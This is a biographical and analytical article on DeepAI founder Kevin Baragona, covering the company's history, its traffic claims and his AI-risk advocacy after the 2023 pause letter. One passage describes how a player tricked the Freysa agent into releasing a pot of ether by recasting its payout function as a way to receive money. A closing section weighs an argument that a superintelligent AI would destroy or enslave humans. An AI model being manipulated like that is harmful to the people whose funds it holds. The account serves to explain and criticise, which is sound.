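# Kevin Baragona: founder of DeepAI and public critic of the AI race

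## Background and the founding of DeepAI, 2016 to 2021

Kevin Baragona is an American software engineer who founded and runs DeepAI, a small company whose website generates pictures, chat replies, short videos and music from typed requests. Basic use is free, and heavier users pay. Outside DeepAI, Baragona is probably best known from news coverage in spring 2023, when he had just signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Reporters have often gone back to him since.

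From 2016 to 2021, DeepAI was a rather different business that mostly offered image recognition to programmers. Few people outside programming had reason to notice it.

### Before DeepAI

Baragona has published very little about his past. DeepAI's biography of him lists "more than a decade" as a software engineer and product developer. His Qwoted profile for journalists, *Kevin Baragona*, lists "over a decade in AI and software engineering". Neither names an employer or a school.

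The only itemised career history of Baragona is Weekday's *Kevin Baragona*, a profile in a recruiters' database. It deserves some caution because such databases tend to assemble profiles automatically, and nobody in particular vouches for this one. The profile begins in Santa Barbara, California, with Underdog Media, an online advertising firm (2011 to 2016), and ParentSquare, which makes messaging software for schools (2014 to 2016). From 2015, it lists him at Opus Logica, a software consultancy in the same area, building web and business applications. From 2016 to 2018, it also lists him at IJK Controls in Pasadena, where he wrote software for gimbals, the motorised mounts that keep a camera or sensor pointed at its target. With its pointing and tracking, that job is the closest of these to DeepAI's later work on images. The profile lists no education.

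Opus Logica's website partly supports one entry. *Our work* lists DeepAI as a client for which the consultancy guided design, gave marketing advice and handled newsletters. The same page carries a testimonial from "Kevin Barragona" (sic), who is happy to have Kris Washburn of Opus Logica on DeepAI's board of directors. The two firms therefore have a fairly close tie, but this doesn't show that Baragona ever worked for the consultancy, because clients write testimonials too.

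If Weekday's dates are roughly right, Baragona had at least one other job, and possibly two, when DeepAI began. That would fit the headline of his later interview with HostingAdvice, *How a Personal Project Turned Into Accessible Text, Image, and Video AI*.

### Making pictures from words in 2016 and 2017

A text-to-image generator is a program that makes a new picture from a written description. In 2016 this was a research topic, and most of the attention went to a method called the generative adversarial network, or GAN.

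A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large set of internal numbers. The generator takes a caption, encoded as a list of numbers, and some random noise, and produces a picture. The discriminator takes a picture and a caption, and estimates whether the pair came from a collection of real captioned photographs or from the generator. The generator adjusts its numbers to produce more convincing pictures when the discriminator detects a generated one, and the discriminator adjusts its own when it mistakes a generated picture for a real one. Training often collapsed, but when it didn't, the generator produced pictures resembling the photographs after many thousands of rounds.

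Generating images from captions required a further change, because a plain discriminator would accept any realistic bird, even if the caption described a different one. In *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016), Scott Reed and colleagues also gave the discriminator real photographs with the wrong captions and trained it to reject them. The generator then had to produce images that matched the caption as well as looking real. Its birds and flowers were recognisable and measured 64 by 64 pixels. The image service that DeepAI now offers to developers returns pictures of 512 by 512 by default, which is 64 times as many pixels.

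The next year, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) improved on this in *AttnGAN* with a system that drew in several stages. At each refinement, it worked on separate regions of the picture and gave most weight to the words relevant to each region, so that "yellow" could affect a bird's wing but not the branch. A second model measured how well the details of a picture matched those of its caption, and the team also used that measurement to train the generator. Microsoft, where some of the team worked, reported a nearly three-fold gain in quality over the best earlier GAN. In its announcement, *Microsoft researchers build a bot that draws what you tell it to* (2018), the company acknowledged remaining flaws that made it obvious a computer had drawn the pictures.

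Whatever DeepAI put online in late 2016 came a year before AttnGAN. Small and smeared is the safe guess.

### 2016 or 2017, and who founded it

Baragona told the technology site Unite.AI that DeepAI began in 2016 as a website with a text-to-image generator, and that he incorporated the company in 2017. DeepAI's About page now dates the start to "late 2016", with the generator and some other generative tools. Joe Foley, who interviewed Baragona for Creative Bloq's *"Please stop me," says AI art generator founder* soon after the open letter, also gave 2016 but wrote that DeepAI started as an AI news portal. HostingAdvice and *DeepAI*, a page in Employbl's directory of start-up employers, both give 2017 as the founding year.

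The dates would all fit if the website opened in 2016 and the corporation followed in 2017. Trademark records lend some support to the 2017 date. Gleanmark's *Deep AI, Inc* lists the corporation's earliest trademark filing as 27 May 2017, which suggests that the company existed by then.

Another trademark date is several months later than "late 2016". According to TrademarkDir's *DEEPAI Trademark*, when the company registered the name DEEPAI for online software services, it declared that it had first used the name on 20 April 2017. I wouldn't give this discrepancy much weight, though.

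[Correction: the last sentence above should read "That is a weak discrepancy, though."]

Trademark owners declare such dates themselves, and a careful lawyer will pick one that documents can prove. The registration also covers only particular services, which Justia's *Deep AI, Inc. Trademarks* describes as developer software and web-based software, so April 2017 may be when DeepAI opened its service for programmers. Still, the trademark records do not support the 2016 date, which comes from statements by Baragona and the company.

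The site's original function is harder to establish. It could have been both a news portal and a picture generator, and DeepAI later published research papers alongside its tools, so Foley may have been describing the publishing side. Both accounts appear to come from interviews with Baragona, so neither independently confirms the other.

The sources also disagree on who founded DeepAI. Employbl names Peter Griggs and Baragona. *DeepAI*, a page on the product-launch site Product Hunt, lists Matthew Reed, Griggs and Baragona, but under a heading that covers founders, developers and designers. HostingAdvice and Creative Bloq mention only Baragona. Griggs evidently worked on the product, but confirming whether he co-founded the company or joined it later would require the incorporation papers.

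### The claim to be first

DeepAI describes its 2016 program as "the first browser-based text-to-image generator". Baragona told HostingAdvice, "As far as we know, we were the first text-to-image service", which is much easier to defend because he claims only that he doesn't know of an earlier one.

Taken literally, the company's account is probably false. In 2001, Bob Coyne and Richard Sproat described WordsEye, a system that assembled three-dimensional scenes from typed sentences using ready-made models of objects. The public could try a version on the web years before 2016. DeepAI presumably means a generator that makes the picture from scratch with a neural network.

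The narrower claim is plausible. Reed and colleagues had released their code, and a competent web developer could have put a trained model behind a text box by the end of 2016. But many others could have done the same. Students and hobbyists often put demonstrations online, then take them down to avoid paying for servers.

In August 2018, the programmer Simon Willison shared an online demo by Cris Valenzuela that turned any typed text into an image. Willison (2018), in *18th August 2018*, called it "ridiculously entertaining". The demo came too late to compete with a 2016 launch, but Willison's reaction is weak evidence that such a tool was still a novelty to a well-informed programmer more than a year and a half later.

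An archived copy of DeepAI's page from 2016 or early 2017 that shows the text box would largely confirm the date. So would a forum post from someone who tried it, or dated records of changes to the code. The team's early contact address used a .host domain, so the first pages may not be under the current .org domain. Checking whether a rival came earlier would also require a search of university and hobby projects from the same months. For now, the only sources for the claim are the company and its founder.

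### Selling vision to programmers

DeepAI's main product in its early years was an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's program send requests to a service and get results back. With the current image API, for example, the program sends DeepAI a line of text such as "A starry night over a serene lake", optionally with a width and height, and receives a picture. The developer doesn't need to train a model or own the expensive computers that run it.

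The early API was mostly for computer vision, which is software that recognises or measures things in photographs and video. In an undated launch note on Product Hunt, the makers offered to recognise objects in images and video frames, supply demographic information about anyone on screen, and identify the cast of any film or television show. They had a real-time demonstration and addressed the note to fellow "makers and hackers".

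The team didn't mention generating images, which is a little odd because it later said it had already opened the first image generation service. The reason may have been commercial. A developer could build a product on object recognition in 2017, but it is hard to see what anyone would have built on a blurred picture of a bird.

Baragona described DeepAI in this period to HostingAdvice as "a collection of deep learning-based tools for developers". (Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers.) According to the same article, DeepAI spent its initial years training large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots, before moving towards smaller ones because of the cost. This is hard to reconcile with the launch note, the trademarks and the directory entry, which all concern images or general machine learning. Very few organisations of any size were training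 large language models in 2017. The interviewer may have combined two periods.

Alongside the tools, the website had a library of research papers and a glossary of machine learning terms. Employbl describes these resources as half of the company's purpose, and an AI agent that anyone could teach as the other half. It says the company's overall mission is to "accelerate the world's transition to artificial intelligence" and that it has between five and ten employees.

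The agent was called Zendo. DeepAI applied to register the name in November 2020 and again in December 2021, according to Justia. It launched Zendo publicly on 24 January 2022. Product Hunt's *Zendo* (2022) describes a service that learned a visual recognition task from very few labelled examples. Users uploaded images and labelled them in a dashboard, and the system trained on them. A warehouse, for example, might label a few dozen photographs of intact and damaged parcels and then have Zendo sort the rest.

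Training a vision model from scratch usually takes many thousands of labelled images. Developers commonly avoid this by starting with a network that has already learned general features, such as edges, textures and shapes, from a huge collection of photographs, then adjusting it with the user's few examples. DeepAI didn't specify its method or give accuracy figures in its product description, so it is unclear how well Zendo worked. The team was small, but according to Employbl's profile, it planned to extend Zendo to "tasks of all kinds" as a step towards a more generally intelligent agent.

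DeepAI and its founder have also described a computer vision product, since discontinued, that served Fortune 100 companies and governments. It may have been Zendo, the recognition API, or something else. The closest thing to a client list is DeepAI's About page, which describes custom vision projects for public bodies. DeepAI says it processed more than 2.4 million satellite images in four weeks for the United Arab Emirates' statistics authority, locating over 200,000 palm trees, and tracked endangered species across years of archived images for the US Fish and Wildlife Service. If the clients confirm this work, it would support the claim about governments, but the projects are undated and may well have come after the product was discontinued. None of the clients named on the page is a Fortune 100 company.

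## DeepAI as a mass consumer service, 2022 to 2026

DeepAI was still selling mainly to software developers when it launched Zendo in January 2022, but by April 2023 it had turned to consumers. That month it announced through California Newswire, a press release service, that it had about 30 generators online. Its most popular tools included a text-to-image generator, a chatbot and an image editor that follows typed instructions, all of which required no programming. Baragona hoped to reach people "who don't even use computers" within a year.

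Two releases in 2022 probably explain the timing. In August the start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model far better than the GANs of 2016, and let anyone download and run it. ChatGPT followed in November and got the public used to typing requests to a machine. DeepAI, a small company that already had generators online and a memorable web address, was well placed to profit from both.

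Baragona has been modest about the service's value. When HostingAdvice asked why the public should have such tools, he said "it's something people want more than need".

### From prompt to picture

Eliaçık (2023), in *DeepAI wants to be the ultimate playground for AI-powered creativity*, describes how visitors use the site without opening an account. A visitor picks a tool, types a description, chooses a style if they want one, and presses a button. The browser sends the text to DeepAI's servers, where a model turns it into a picture for the visitor to download.

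DeepAI is a freemium service. Free users see advertising, and in 2023 DeepAI also posted their pictures to a public feed. A subscription, DeepAI Pro, removes the advertisements, keeps pictures private and raises the usage limits. In 2023 it also included API access to the same generators.

DeepAI has kept adding tools and options. By mid-2024 its image generator offered three models (Standard, HD and Genius) and more than 100 styles, while its video generator made clips of one or two seconds. In mid-2026 its homepage also listed voice chat, a mathematics helper, a photo editor, a detector for AI-made images and an "AI Humanizer", among other tools. Humanizers usually rewrite machine-generated text so that it reads as if a person wrote it.

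### Where the models come from

DeepAI doesn't build most of this from nothing. As HostingAdvice reported, the cost had put it off training large language models.

DeepAI has generated pictures at least partly with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model it hosts on its own service. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, guided by the prompt. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture and expands it at the end, so it can run on a single good graphics card.

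DeepAI also fine-tunes models, which means training a finished model a bit further on a smaller, chosen collection, such as a set of watercolours, until its output tends toward that style. Fine-tuning costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did.

It is less clear whose models the chatbot uses. Baragona told HostingAdvice that the team thinks a lot about "the different models on the market", and that it tests a new model before release and generally adopts it only if it beats the old one. DeepAI seems to switch between its own models and other companies' as they improve. The homepage doesn't name any of them, so users can't tell from it whose model produced an answer or whether the chatbot will still use that model next month.

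### "Sort of stolen data"

In his April 2023 interview with Creative Bloq, Baragona conceded that many image generators were "trained on sort of stolen data" and called this "not good", an unusually frank admission for the owner of an image generator. He was more guarded about DeepAI's own model, saying the company "used open-source data sets to fine-tune our own special models".

This is only a partial answer, because fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on another collection, and Baragona didn't say which. "Open-source" also doesn't mean that the artists agreed. Stable Diffusion itself was trained on an openly available index of pictures from across the web, and many of the people who made those pictures objected strongly.

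Baragona also insisted that Stable Diffusion can't reproduce an artist's work verbatim, because its images are "fuzzier" than the originals. That is generally about right, but a few months earlier Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had extracted around a hundred near-copies of training images from the model, mostly of pictures that appeared many times in its training data.

DeepAI has also changed what it says about who owns the output. In 2023 it said it made no claim on the copyright, but by 2026 it was promising users "full ownership of everything you create". The older wording was safer, because the US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine generated without enough human authorship, so many of these pictures may have no copyright at all. A user can sell such a picture but probably can't stop others from copying it.

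### A cent a picture

In April 2023, Pro cost $4.99 a month and included 500 images, or about one cent per image. Extra images came in blocks of 500 for $5. Someone who needed 1,200 images in a month would have paid $14.99 for the subscription and two extra blocks, or about 1.25 cents per image.

By October the plan had separate allowances, which Eliaçık lists as 500 generator calls, 1,750 chat messages and 60 "Genius Mode" messages, and $5 bought a refill of any of them. At those rates an ordinary chat message cost about 0.3 cents and a Genius message 8.3 cents, nearly 30 times as much. The Genius model was presumably much more expensive for DeepAI to run.

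By mid-2026 the price of Pro had doubled to $9.99. The homepage now offers "high-volume usage" without giving a number, so readers can't work out the price per image from it. If the allowance were still 500 images, each would cost two cents, but DeepAI may well have raised the allowance.

These prices partly support Baragona's main argument for the technology. He told Creative Bloq that "AI makes creativity really, really cheap", as Google did with information. He expects that as the cost falls towards zero, the world will get much more creative work, including inventions and science. His example was an artist with a block who quickly generates 30 ideas (30 cents on the 2023 plan) and makes something better from one of them.

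Images have clearly become cheap to produce, but that may not lead to more good art. Joe Foley, who conducted the interview, judged DeepAI's generator "nowhere near as powerful" as DALL-E 2, Midjourney or Stable Diffusion. He found that it didn't follow instructions strictly and that its fixed styles interfered with any style named in the prompt. (DeepAI also hosted Stable Diffusion, so he was presumably judging the company's own model.) Baragona said in 2024 that the chat and image services were "as good as anyone else's". The service may have improved since Foley's remarks, which are a year older, but Foley, unlike Baragona, had nothing to sell.

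### Testing the growth claims

In the April 2023 release, DeepAI claimed to have ten times as many users as a year before. HostingAdvice later reported that the user base grew 15-fold between 2017 and 2023. Neither figure comes with a starting number, so they don't show how many users DeepAI had.

Together, the two figures imply that DeepAI grew very little between 2017 and 2022. Suppose it had 100 users in 2017. It would then have had 1,500 in 2023. If that was ten times the figure for 2022, it had 150 users in 2022, which means it had grown by only about 8% a year. If the user base also kept growing after April 2023, growth before 2022 was even slower. Either DeepAI was almost stagnant until the generative AI boom and then grew rapidly, or the two figures count different things. The first explanation is quite believable for a company that had been selling image recognition to programmers.

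Outside estimates give a better idea of DeepAI's scale. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, the World Bank economists Liu and Wang (2024) ranked 40 generative AI sites using data from Semrush, which estimates web traffic from samples of people's browsing. Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) repeated the exercise with 60 sites in a paper of the same title. Similarweb (2025) makes its own estimates in a broadly similar way, and a directory of AI tools publishes monthly figures that draw on Semrush and other sources.

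| Month | Source | Estimated visits | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Liu and Wang | 31.1 million | 6th of 40 |
| April 2024 | Liu and colleagues | 16.6 million | 10th |
| February 2025 | Similarweb | 16.3 million | |
| February 2025 | AI tools directory | 24.2 million | |
| April 2025 | Liu and colleagues | 28.0 million | 11th of 60 |
| December 2025 | AI tools directory | 14.3 million | 53rd |

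DeepAI almost certainly didn't lose half its visitors between March and April 2024. Semrush revises its past estimates when it changes its methods, and the 2025 paper used a new set of estimates. Midjourney's figure also halved between those two months. Liu and colleagues warn readers to be careful with this kind of comparison. In their data, DeepAI's traffic grew by 69% in the year to April 2025. The two estimates for February 2025 also differ by almost half, so any single figure here could probably be off by a similar amount.

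Even so, every estimate puts the site in the tens of millions of visits a month, which is a lot for such a small company. In Liu and Wang's ranking for March 2024, DeepAI was just behind Anthropic's Claude and ahead of Microsoft's Copilot. ChatGPT had about 75 times as many visits as DeepAI.

The traffic estimates also cast some doubt on the fifteenfold figure. If visits grew at the same rate as users, DeepAI would already have had one to two million visits a month in 2017. That is a lot for a new site aimed at programmers, although its glossary and research library may have drawn readers from search engines.

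The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ranks AI products by unique monthly visitors, using Similarweb's data. According to Moore and Zhao (2025), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, DeepAI had made every edition of the firm's web top 50 except the first, published in September 2023. Moore (2024), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, counted 22 newcomers in the second edition, so DeepAI must have been one of them. Moore and Zhao class it as a general assistant, and both World Bank papers list it as a chatbot. The company takes pride in its early image generator, but DeepAI seems to have found its place mostly as a chat service.

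### "More than 5% of Americans"

In mid-2026 DeepAI's homepage read "Answering billions of questions for more than 5% of Americans!" Five per cent of Americans is about 17 million people.

This is far too high for a monthly figure. The directory estimates that DeepAI had 7.0 million unique visitors worldwide in December 2025. Even if all of them were American, they would make up about 2% of the US population, and only roughly two in five visits came from the United States. Unique visitor counts also tend to be too high, because someone who uses both a phone and a laptop can be counted twice. The estimate may leave out people who use DeepAI's mobile app, but they would have to outnumber the website's visitors several times over to make up the difference.

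The claim is more plausible over a longer period. The same directory's monthly estimates for 2025 add up to about 267 million visits. If two-fifths came from the United States all year, that is a little over 100 million American visits, or about six for each of 17 million people. DeepAI doesn't give a period, and the claim could easily be true if it means "have used it at some point".

DeepAI's estimated visits peaked at 31.8 million in March 2025 and had fallen by more than half by December. Its Similarweb rank also fell, from 3,736th in the world in February 2025 to 7,437th by August 2026.

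Moore (2026), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, offers an explanation that probably applies to DeepAI: as ChatGPT and Gemini improved their built-in image generators, people had less reason to visit a separate site. Seven image generators made the first Andreessen Horowitz list, but only three remained in 2026, and Midjourney had dropped from the top ten to 46th. The remaining sites mostly served particular creative communities. DeepAI is a generalist that competes on price and ease of use, and its largest rivals now give away much of what it sells.

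### The company and its founder

As chief executive, Baragona answers for the company in interviews, on subjects ranging from model testing to training data. He told Creative Bloq that the company was "my only livelihood". Employbl lists DeepAI as having five to ten employees, which is the only indication of its size and may be out of date.

DeepAI's funding is mostly guesswork, since the company names no investors and gives no revenue on its homepage. A company this small wouldn't need many subscribers to support itself, though. If one in a thousand of its December 2025 visitors paid $9.99, that would bring in about $70,000 a month, before any income from advertising or developers. DeepAI doesn't seem to spend much on attracting visitors either, since by the directory's estimate nearly all of them arrived directly, through unpaid search results or by links from other sites. It had enough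 money in 2025 to become the main sponsor of Tuvalu's national futsal team.

### Custom vision projects

DeepAI also takes commissions for computer vision, the field it started out selling to programmers. Besides its work for the United Arab Emirates and the US Fish and Wildlife Service, DeepAI lists several conservation projects. It built a system with Wildlife Protection Solutions that finds endangered animals in aerial pictures and in photographs from camera traps, which passing animals trigger. It mapped where species live for the Catalina Island Conservancy in California and processed images of threatened forest birds for a University of Hawaiʻi project. It also wrote software for the International Astronomical Search Collaboration that looks for asteroids by picking out objects that move between telescope images.

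DeepAI's technical description is ordinary and credible. The company says it uses larger neural networks for big batches of images and smaller ones for devices in remote places, where a camera may have no usable connection.

The company says the wildlife system cut field teams' response time by 40%, the Catalina maps brought restoration planning forward by a full season, and the asteroid software tripled the collaboration's search capacity. It doesn't explain how these results were measured or quote any of the partners, whose own reports would be better evidence.

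Processing the Emirates project's 2.4 million satellite images in four weeks would mean handling about one image a second around the clock, which a small team with rented computers could easily do. The count of about 200,000 palm trees is harder to explain, because DeepAI calls the result a nationwide inventory and the Emirates have many millions of date palms. The figure may cover only part of the country, or only the trees that the software could identify individually.

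## From enthusiast to public critic, 2022 to 2026

Baragona grew increasingly alarmed by the AI boom that gave DeepAI its audience. "I wasn't worried about AI at all until a year ago," he told Creative Bloq in spring 2023. In June 2023, he told The Sun that he had been on "Team Accelerate" but had "switched sides" (*AI scientists are developing a ‘digital brain’ that will surpass humans*).

If "a year ago" is literal, his worry began in spring 2022. Months earlier, with Zendo, DeepAI had still been aiming for a more general agent. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turned captions into detailed and often photorealistic pictures. Baragona had worked on text-to-image software since it was producing 64-pixel images of birds, so he was better placed than most to see how much the technology had improved.

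It is only a guess that he had DALL-E 2 in mind, since he blamed "exponential progress" in general and named no product. Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT followed later in 2022. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, and a week later Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public. Someone looking back during this run of releases might easily say "a year ago" and mean "before ChatGPT". His known public warnings all came after the pause letter, so his own recollection is the only evidence that he worried earlier.

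### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, the day after Bard opened. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree to one quickly. The laboratories would use the pause to write shared safety rules with independent experts, which outsiders would audit. In the longer run, the signatories wanted regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

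The institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign, so Baragona presumably did not help write it. On 29 March Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, whose Stable Diffusion model DeepAI was hosting.

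Baragona confirmed in several interviews that he had signed the letter. A blogger's copy of the names, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), also includes him at number 377 as "Kevin Baragona, DeepAI, CEO". That entry alone would be weak evidence, because pranksters had added false names before the official launch and the institute vouched only for the signatories at the top of its list.

Signing the letter did not require DeepAI to change its business. The institute explained in its FAQ that it did not want to halt AI research in general or the use of products already on the market, and that the pause would affect only "a very small pool of actors". It suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure of a system's power and pausing runs above some threshold. DeepAI, which built little from scratch, was far below any plausible threshold. If every laboratory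 had obeyed, DeepAI could have kept selling everything on its site, and at most would have waited longer for better models to adopt.

This is relevant to the charge of hypocrisy, which Joe Foley raised fairly gently when he interviewed Baragona for Creative Bloq. Baragona replied that the company was his only livelihood. A better answer would have been that the pause didn't apply to companies like his, though that also means he gave up little by signing.

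No major laboratory paused in response. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company wasn't yet training GPT-5. He didn't present this as compliance, and he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. In May Google announced that it was already training Gemini, its next flagship model. Musk, the most famous signatory, launched his own AI company in July.

### The press finds a worried chief executive

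The letter quickly made Baragona a commentator. DeepAI's press page lists Daily Mail articles on 30 and 31 March 2023, just after the letter became news. The 31 March article, *The sprint to perfect AI is the 21st century's nuclear arms race*, called him a "tech mogul", although his company had perhaps ten employees.

His quoted words are milder than the newspaper's headline and photo caption. The headline attributed the arms-race comparison to him, but his closest quoted remark is "AI superintelligence is like the nuclear weapons of software", which concerns machines that did not yet exist. The caption changed this to a claim that artificial intelligence "has become" the nuclear weapon of software. According to the headline, he also feared that AI could "enslave humans", but he said that AI will destroy or enslave people if they are to it as chimps are to people. The newspaper itself wrote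 the passages about AI stealing nuclear codes and starting world wars.

He was also fairly careful about Bill Gates and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, neither of whom had signed. Baragona said he could "only speculate" about their reasons, then suggested that "they're signing the checks to expedite AI's progress". He added that Microsoft and Google might not want to retreat over "unsubstantiated fears".

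By June he had dropped some of this care himself. "This is the nuclear weapons of software," he told The Sun, now talking about technology that companies were already releasing. The Sun's headline added a demand to "stop everything NOW", which appears nowhere in his quotations. He called for a much narrower ban on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or pictures that imitate a real person's voice or face. The newspaper also credited him with "a decade of his life" in generative AI, although DeepAI was about seven years old.

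Copies of both tabloid articles circulate on an unrelated website, so their exact wording should be treated with a little caution, though the quotations sound like him. The Sun and Creative Bloq both quote him as saying "What are we building here? Why do we need this stuff?", so either Baragona repeated himself or The Sun copied the line.

He talked less about the end of the world in other interviews that season. On 31 May, Erie News Now, a local broadcaster in Pennsylvania, quoted his warning that AI face search could use one photograph of a person to find potentially every other picture of them online. He said that private companies and governments already had the technology, and told viewers that being afraid wouldn't help them and that they should be informed instead. In June he complained to Fox News that ChatGPT was "famously quite left-leaning" and mentioned that DeepAI was developing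 video games that use AI. Fox also repeated as fact DeepAI's claim to have offered the first online text-to-image generator.

The press page lists coverage from the same months by Newsmax, the Indian news channel WION and the San Francisco Bay Area station KTVU. The page mixes interviews with articles that only mention DeepAI, so its length is a poor guide to how often reporters spoke to him.

### Doomer, or a little bit conflicted?

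Baragona described his position quite differently from one interview to the next. *AI doomerism*, a mid-2023 article in the newsletter Brainbox, recounts that three minutes into the conversation he said "I consider myself an AI doomer", meaning someone who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He told Fox News he was "a little bit conflicted". In Digital Nation's *DeepAI founder on the risks of artificial intelligence*, also from 2023, he predicted an economic boom and said that, regulation aside, AI would "most likely" be really good for everyone's lives.

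These views are compatible. Someone who gives catastrophe a one-in-five chance could honestly call himself a doomer and still expect things to turn out well. Baragona doesn't seem to have given a probability in these interviews, so it is hard to tell whether his opinion changed or he was answering different questions.

His views on policy are harder to reconcile. He complained to The Sun that there was "zero regulation", and he had signed a letter asking for new regulators and, if necessary, a government moratorium. Yet he told Digital Nation that he would not regulate AI specifically. He preferred to punish particular harms strictly, such as using a deepfake to impersonate a politician, and let the technology "develop as freely as possible". Under this approach, a government would have no grounds for stopping a training run, because a model still in training hasn't harmed anyone.

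He may have signed the letter to raise the alarm and cared less about its specific proposals. He told The Sun that the hope was "to give humanity a break to act", but "if anything it's a symbolic act to get people thinking". He still called a six-month pause "a really good first step" when he spoke to Brainbox, though he accepted that none was coming.

### Did the letter move Washington?

Baragona nevertheless told Digital Nation that the letter had got people thinking, and pointed to the congressional hearings on AI then under way. He later called signing "largely a symbolic gesture", but suggested that it may have helped persuade the US government to fund a $140 million department to oversee AI under Vice President Kamala Harris.

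There was no such department. The figure matches a White House (2023) announcement on 4 May that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, was committing $140 million to seven new AI research institutes. NSF's own announcement described the money the same way. Each institute brings together several universities and could receive up to $20 million over five years, according to *NSF Announces $140 Million Investment In Seven Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*, a notice from TRAILS, one of the seven. That is at most $28 million a year for all of them. The institutes work in fields including agriculture, climate, education and cybersecurity, and have no power to inspect AI companies or stop them from doing anything.

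The White House announcement mentions Vice President Harris because she and other officials were to meet the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI that day and press them on their responsibility to make products safe before release. Fox News reported that the White House had named her "AI czar" to lead its new initiative. Baragona probably confused the grants with her separate role, an easy mistake to make from headlines.

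The timing also suggests that the letter didn't lead to the funding. The announcement came only six weeks after the letter, and research agencies usually need a year or more to invite proposals from universities, review them and choose winners. The programme also already had 18 institutes before the seven additions brought the total to 25.

The letter may have made the White House keener to publicise what it was doing, or to hold the meeting with the chief executives, but this is hard to separate from the effect of ChatGPT, which had given politicians plenty of reason to take an interest. According to the institute's FAQ, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, used the letter to urge its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. This is a better example of the letter's influence because it is a specific response, though the institute is not a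 neutral judge of its own campaign.

In June 2023, Baragona also had a different opinion of the supposed department's leader. When Fox News asked whether he had confidence in Washington, he said, "Well, they put Kamala Harris in charge, so not really."

### From 2024 to 2026

Baragona gave an interview in July 2024 and spoke at the Smart Cloud Show in South Korea that September. Two other comments, which survive as undated summaries on his Qwoted profile, are about more practical problems than superintelligence.

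One is about decentralised finance, in which software on a blockchain handles loans and payments without a bank. Baragona cited a $47,000 theft of the cryptocurrency ether as evidence that people can manipulate AI systems. The sum matches the case of Freysa, an AI agent that held a pot of money in a public game in November 2024. Its developers had instructed it never to release the money, and players paid a fee for each message they sent to try to persuade it. After hundreds of failed attempts, one player convinced Freysa that the function for sending money out was for accepting incoming money. The player then offered a contribution, and Freysa used that function to accept it, which sent the player the entire pot.

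If he meant that case, he made the comment in late November 2024 or later. He sensibly recommended multi-factor authentication and human review of high-risk transactions. Freysa had failed because it was easy to fool, which is almost the opposite of the superhuman cunning he had warned tabloid readers about.

The other comment concerns an "AI operating system", a common layer that would connect a business's AI tools. Baragona thought an open version could lower costs, as Android did for phones, but warned of "premium prices" if a few companies controlled it. This is a natural worry for the owner of a small AI company that has to compete with very large ones.

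As of March 2026, DeepAI's press page listed nothing after December 2024. Small companies often stop updating such pages, so the gap is weak evidence and doesn't show that Baragona had changed his mind again.

Baragona had at least one chance to restate his position in October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk, described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute now counts 134,015 signatures, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter. It is not known whether Baragona signed. Signing would be consistent with what he told the tabloids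 in 2023, but not with his advice to Digital Nation.

Baragona had said in The Sun interview that ending the AI race would require leading experts, including those in China, to come to the table and agree, and that this was "not going to happen". Part of this has now happened. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories had asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI down, should that become necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask for an immediate pause, and the prominent signatories Fortune named all work for American-owned companies.

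## What Baragona argues about superintelligence, and the replies

Baragona doesn't seem to have written out his case against superintelligence. He made it in remarks to reporters, mostly in 2023, usually through comparisons that imply arguments without spelling them out. Some of these arguments are better than others.

### Chimps and humans

In his Daily Mail interview, Baragona likened a conflict with superintelligence to a war between chimps and humans. The humans win because they are far smarter and have better technology. In steps:

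1. When two species fight, the much more intelligent one wins.
2. A superintelligent AI would be to people as people are to chimps.
3. So the AI would destroy or enslave people.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise only covers what happens once a fight starts. The argument also needs the premise that the AI's aims would conflict with ours. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne include this premise in *AI Safety* when they describe the usual worry, which is that a superhuman AI could pursue any kind of goal, and some goals might require destroying humanity.

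Baragona came closest to supplying the premise in *AI doomerism*, where he called a technology smarter than people "quite likely to be a natural threat to humanity", but this more or less restates the conclusion. He added that nobody can easily predict what such a technology would do, but that doesn't mean it would be hostile.

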